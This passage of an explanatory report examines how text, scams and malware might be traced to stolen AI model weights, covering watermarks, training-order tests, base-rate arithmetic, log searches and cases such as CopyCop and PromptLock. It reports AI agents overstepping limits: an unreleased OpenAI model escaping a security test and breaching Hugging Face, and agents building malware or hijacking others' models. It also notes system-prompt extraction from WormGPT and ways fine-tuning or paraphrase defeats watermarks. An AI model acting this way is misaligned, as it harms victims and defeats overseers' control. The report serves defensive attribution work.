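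Fine-tuning weakens this version too. When the researchers fine-tuned the tiny story-writing model on documents equal in number to 1% of those in its original training, the test lost its power even with 32,000 tokens of text. Fine-tuning a leading model on the same share would take a very long run that few thieves could afford. But it is unclear whether the loss of power depends on that share or on something else, such as how much the fine-tuning changes the model's writing.

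A leading lab could run the test on its own models, since it has the training data, the order in which the data was used and the checkpoints. Repeating even 1% of the training several times would be expensive, but the lab could prepare the retrained copies once and reuse them for every suspicious text. Outsiders would find it harder to check the result, because labs keep their training data secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

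A positive result would be much better evidence of descent than a similar writing style. Kimi K3 may have been trained on Claude's answers, but it was not trained on Claude's training data in the same order, so any correlation should be much weaker than in a stolen copy. But the test can't distinguish a stolen copy from the official service, because both have the same training history.

### How often a match is right

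Rare texts are as much of a problem for passive attribution as for detectors of planted marks. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the texts on a platform comes from the stolen model, and a detector catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are close to what the five-model classifier achieved: its errors amounted to 2.9% of the texts, so each model wrongly received about 0.7% of the other models' texts on average. The chance that a flagged text really comes from the stolen model is

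P = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

where π is the share of texts from the stolen model, *a* is the true-positive rate and *b* is the false-positive rate. With these numbers, P is 0.00097 / (0.00097 + 0.00999), or about 9%.

For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. No test of passive attribution described here comes close to that rate when identifying a single model among unknown alternatives. The same detector is more useful when investigators already have good reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 of the texts they examine came from the stolen model, about 92% of its flags would be correct.

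Pooling several texts from one source can help a great deal if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose one account posted every text in a group, and the stolen model wrote either all of them or none. With the original share of 1 in 1,000, the probability that the model wrote them is 9% after one flagged text, 90% after two and 99.9% after three. Each extra flag multiplies the odds by 97, the ratio of the two detection rates.

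That assumption fails when another model writes like the stolen one. Suppose the 1% false-alarm rate comes entirely from accounts that run Kimi K3, and the detector flags everything they post. Three flagged texts from one account then leave the probability at about 8%, slightly lower than after the first, because the detector sometimes misses the stolen model's texts but always flags Kimi's. Even three hundred texts from the same account would not help, because the false alarms share a cause.

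Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, measured the effect of pooling in a related task that requires querying the models. They asked 51 models for lists of 294 numbers and trained a classifier to identify each model from its list. Accuracy rose from 92.7% with one list to 96.1% with two, but only to 97.4% with five. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote over five lists would have been wrong well under 1% of the time.

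With one list, about a third of the errors confused models from different developers. Pooling four or five lists removed these accidental confusions, and every remaining error was between models from the same developer, which write in similar ways. A large collection of the flood appeals could therefore be strong evidence that their source writes like Claude, without showing whether it is a stolen Claude model, the official service or an imitator.

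## Tracing disinformation, fraud and attack material to a leaked model

Nobody has publicly traced a fake news site, a scam or a piece of malware to stolen frontier weights. The closest evidence comes from people who ran open-weight models on their own machines. Like someone running stolen weights, they controlled the sampler and sent no requests to the developer. Investigators have very different evidence to work with in fake news, scam and malware cases.

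| | Fake news sites | Scam messages | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text available | Thousands of articles a month | Often under 50 tokens each, with many near-copies | A few files |
| Entropy | Moderate, but lower in rewritten news | Moderate, but little in total | Low |
| Translation and editing | Common | Names swapped, sometimes translated | Compiling removes comments and many names |
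| Can investigators query the model? | Rarely | Yes, if a chatbot answers victims | Only if the program contacts a model |
| Signals that could work | Weight watermark, leftover model replies | Fingerprint questions, watermark over many different messages | Model name or server address in the program |

### A network of fake news sites

CopyCop is a Russian influence network whose websites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. It used AI to copy, translate and edit stories from real news outlets. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 19,000 articles a month. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts about 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025, some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

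Analysts at Recorded Future, a security company, concluded that the network very likely hosts its own model. They had four main clues:

- Some articles still contained the model's replies to the operators. One from February 2025 mentioned "my knowledge cutoff of January 2023", and another asked for more context.
- In March 2025 a website linked to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the network, showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models.
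- In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models locally.
- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

This is good evidence that CopyCop runs its own model and that the model derives from Llama. The evidence for the exact version is weaker. The analysts looked for a Llama model with a cutoff near January 2023 and named the two most popular uncensored candidates, both with 8 billion weights. But they acknowledge that a model's stated cutoff can be wrong, and popularity is a poor guide to what one operator downloaded. They also call the candidates versions of Llama 3.1, although both names and the March 2023 cutoff they rely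 on belong to the original Llama 3.

One of the fake fact-checking sites shared a network address in Russia with several of Dougan's personal projects, though the articles didn't identify him. When the US Treasury announced sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that supports the network, it said that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, directed and funded the centre. The Treasury also said the centre had built its own server for AI tools because foreign hosting companies would have blocked it.

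If CopyCop had used a stolen model with a weight watermark, the amount of text it published would have helped investigators detect the watermark. At an assumed 400 tokens per article, 19,000 articles a month come to 7.6 million tokens. Fine-tuning might weaken a watermark so much that detecting it takes 200,000 tokens, but the network published that much in a day. Investigators would first have to remove duplicates, because CopyCop mirrors whole sites at other addresses.

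A month of articles would also be enough text for the memorised-string test by Kuditipudi and colleagues. However, further training weakens the test, and many strings in a rewritten article come from the original journalist, not from text the model memorised.

Writing style would help less. Rewriting was among the hardest tasks for the eight-model classifier of Modarres and colleagues. Rewriting also makes it harder to tell that AI wrote a text at all. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 96.5% of texts that a model wrote from its own ideas, but in 81.2% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or reworked the prose.

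Even a perfect trace might miss the most damaging material. Of 35 CopyCop sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news, which makes the network look real. Recorded Future believes that staff at the Moscow centre, and sometimes Dougan, prepare the invented stories that appear on other sites. At least one of those stories also went through a model, as shown by a note at the end about "this rewrite".

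### A run of scam messages

A text message about a missed delivery may have only 40 tokens. In the original green-list test, with half the vocabulary on the list, about 80% of the tokens in marked text were green. At that rate, a 40-token message would have 32 green tokens and a z-score of 3.8, just short of the usual threshold of 4. A watermark in the weights would often be weaker.

Ten different messages from the same source would together have a z of about 12. But scammers often send thousands of people the same message with only the name changed, and a thousand near-copies contain hardly more evidence than one. The green-list pattern also disappears if the fraudster uses a stolen model to write the flood appeal in English and another program to translate it, because all the tokens change.

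Scams that involve a conversation are more promising. A fake romance or investment scheme can last for weeks, so an investigator who poses as a victim can collect thousands of tokens and choose the questions. If the developer has planted fingerprints as ordinary-sounding questions, several investigators could spread a hundred of them over many conversations. But a person may be writing the answers, or software may be screening out odd questions, so a failed check would prove little.

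There appears to be no published case of investigators identifying a self-hosted model from the wording of scam messages. The public evidence is about the tools criminals use. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reports that criminals increasingly use uncensored models, which anyone can download and run with Ollama. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such models as the basis of criminal services and point out that they are hard even to identify among the open models on Hugging Face.

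One of these services is Nytheon AI. Its makers quantized several freely available models to run on ordinary hardware and gave them all the same permissive instructions, according to the security company Cato Networks (2025). An investigator who traced a scam message to one of those models would not have identified Nytheon or the customer who sent the message.

In 2025 Cato's researchers got two chatbots sold under the name "WormGPT" to reveal their system prompts. One chatbot ran on Grok, which xAI hosts, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. xAI's logs might lead to the account of whoever sold the Grok chatbot, but Mistral would have no such logs for the Mixtral one if its seller hosted the model.

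For most scams, the urgent question is who is responsible, and identifying the model does little to answer it. In a fraudulent flood appeal, for example, the bank details are a better lead to a person than anything in the wording.

### Malicious software

Code is the hardest kind of text to trace by watermark because it has low entropy. Attackers also often distribute compiled programs, and compiling removes the comments and many of the names, where a model has the most freedom.

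Under favourable conditions, a program's style can identify the model that wrote it. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes a classifier that distinguished between programs written by closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. But the classifier worked with a known set of models, and an investigator with one compiled file from an unknown source has a much harder task.

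The model is easier to identify if the malicious program calls it while running. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET searched through files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and found samples of a program it named PromptLock. ESET (2025) reported that the program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, through Ollama to write scripts for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The program contained the prompts and the instructions for calling the model, so ESET could identify the model without analysing the style of its output.

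ESET had never seen PromptLock in an attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept. Its developers then contacted ESET. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it as a research prototype. ESET had correctly identified the model it used, but had not learned from the samples who wrote the program or why.

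A stolen frontier model would probably be too large to run on a victim's computer, so a program like PromptLock would have to contact a server running the model. Investigators could then try to seize the server or, with legal authority, query the model. They would have no such lead if the thief had used the model only to write the program beforehand.

Two cases from 2026 involved AI agents that carried out the attack themselves. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model had driven the attack, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight. Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) identified the attackers as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. Its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, which would not have been possible if a criminal had been running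 a stolen copy.

In November an AI agent accidentally revealed which model it ran on. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how researchers at the software company JFrog found a fake model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program had run on the machine where the agent built it and published that machine's secrets. The secrets showed that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 and included its API key, which OpenAI could match to an account. An agent that used stolen weights would have no such key, but a similar leak might reveal the address of the machine running them.

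Investigators made these identifications using leftover replies, program code, leaked secrets, the operators' own statements and the developer's internal records. None relied on a watermark or writing style. Most of the clues they used could also appear if the model were stolen, but they depend on somebody making a mistake.

### When nothing in the logs matches

A developer might also infer a theft from missing records:

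1. The suspicious text came from a particular model.
2. Only the developer runs that model.
3. The developer's records contain no such text.

If all three statements are true and the records are complete, somebody else must be running a copy. In practice each statement is uncertain, and a simple ratio shows how much a failed search adds:

R = (1 − f) / (e + (1 − e)m)

R is how many times more likely the search is to find nothing if a stolen copy wrote the text than if the official service did. *e* is the share of the official service's output that the developer can't search, *m* is the share of the searchable output that the search misses, and *f* is the rate of false matches.

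In Krishna and colleagues' best result, a search for paraphrased text had an *m* of about 3% and an *f* of 1%. The table uses those figures and assumes that, before the search, investigators put the chance of a stolen copy at 1%.

| Official output the developer can't search | R | Chance of a stolen copy after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 25% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 3% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

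Complete logs would make a failed search a serious warning, though still not proof. With large gaps in the logs, it means almost nothing.

Short retention periods and zero-retention agreements create such gaps, and *e* is much higher for older texts. Many leading models are also available through cloud companies and resellers, which makes the second statement false and spreads the records across several firms. The developer can ask those firms and customers to search their own records, but one of them may be responsible for the text.

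Paraphrasing makes the search less reliable. In the worst setting Krishna and colleagues tested, the search missed 20% of paraphrased texts, which lowers R to about 5 even with complete logs.

Look-alike models such as Kimi K3 undermine the first statement, and a rival can produce one without sending the developer any requests. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct extraction. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own altered version. The developer therefore needs a weight watermark or a test of training order before it can rely on the first statement. Even a watermark can spread to other models if they are trained on marked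 text.

Finding more texts that don't match the logs strengthens the evidence of a leak only if a single gap in the logs couldn't explain them all. A hundred unmatched flood appeals, for example, could all come from one customer whose answers the provider never stores.

The argument should work best for a model that the developer has never released, because there are no customers or resellers to account for and the internal records are much smaller. It can still fail, as the intrusion at Hugging Face shows. An unreleased OpenAI model had got out of a security test and was active on another company's systems, though nobody had stolen it. A developer who checked only the customer logs would have found nothing and might have announced a theft.

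A failed search of the logs is therefore a reason to look for a break-in, starting with the developer's own tests and anyone else with authorised access. If the developer uses separate watermarks in the weights and the sampler, a text with only the weights watermark would be better evidence than a failed search, because it doesn't depend on how long anyone kept the logs.

### What a successful trace gives

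The main benefit of tracing is that a reliable match in a text found online could be the developer's first sign of a theft. The developer could then try to find and close the intruder's route before the next model is ready, and alert the authorities and other companies that use the same systems.

A trace could also support a lawsuit or a prosecution. Judges in American federal courts use the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 case, to decide whether to admit expert evidence. Mikros lists the factors they consider: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely experts accept it. A weight watermark with a calculated false-positive rate meets these criteria better than a classifier whose errors depend on which models it has seen.

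The defence could still point out that the calculated rate may be an average over keys the developer never used, and that existing detectors of AI text wrongly flag many people who write in English as a second language. Outside experts might also ask for the watermark key or the model itself, which a developer would be reluctant to hand over.

A text match is probably more useful as grounds for a search than as the main evidence at trial. If the police find the server, the developer can compare the weights on it directly with its own. Governments can impose sanctions without first winning a court case. The Treasury's announcement about the Moscow centre relied on evidence of who had directed and paid for the work. A match to a stolen model could add to such evidence but not replace it.

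Tracing text to a stolen model doesn't identify who ran the model. A thief can sell the files, rent out access or post them publicly, so the person who generated the text may have had nothing to do with the theft. The machine running the model may also belong to someone else. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Investigators who traced such an attack to the model's server would find that it belonged to another victim.

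### How much the loss matters

Some people doubt that losing these tracing signals matters much, because anyone can already produce unmarked text with an open model. The internet security blog Educated Guesswork argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical, because they can turn to open models that are already powerful enough.

Such models are easy to find. ThreatDown, a security company, counted 6,644 on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety behaviour and tested 20 of them. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, while modified ones complied far more often.

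CopyCop is evidence for this view. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's stories regularly reached large audiences on social media, even though the model behind them was probably small enough to run on a home computer. Someone writing a fake flood appeal would gain even less from stealing a frontier model.

Some uses do depend on a model's ability. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face ran with weakened refusals and without the public service's filters, conditions close to those a thief could arrange. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two researchers described the incident at the Black Hat security conference, and that the models' actions showed what could happen if hackers obtained them.

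A developer that never meant to publish a model may also have left dangerous abilities in it and relied on filters in the hosted service. Companies that release weights can prepare for people running the model without such filters. Microsoft, for instance, told Carrier Management (2026) that it assesses the risks of self-hosted use before a release.

Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals made it worse at following instructions, which would help explain the stray replies in CopyCop's articles. A stolen frontier model that kept its full ability would probably leave fewer stray replies, so investigators would lose some of the evidence that has helped them so far.

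A stolen model's advantage won't last indefinitely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States. Once an open model can do the same things, a criminal has little reason to use the stolen one. An early warning is therefore most useful in the first months after a theft, when defenders can still fix weaknesses that only the stolen model can exploit.

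The sceptics are largely right about fake news and most scams, because cheap open models can already produce them. Their argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where a more capable model can do things that others can't. But a watermark is least likely to work on attack code, because its entropy is so low.
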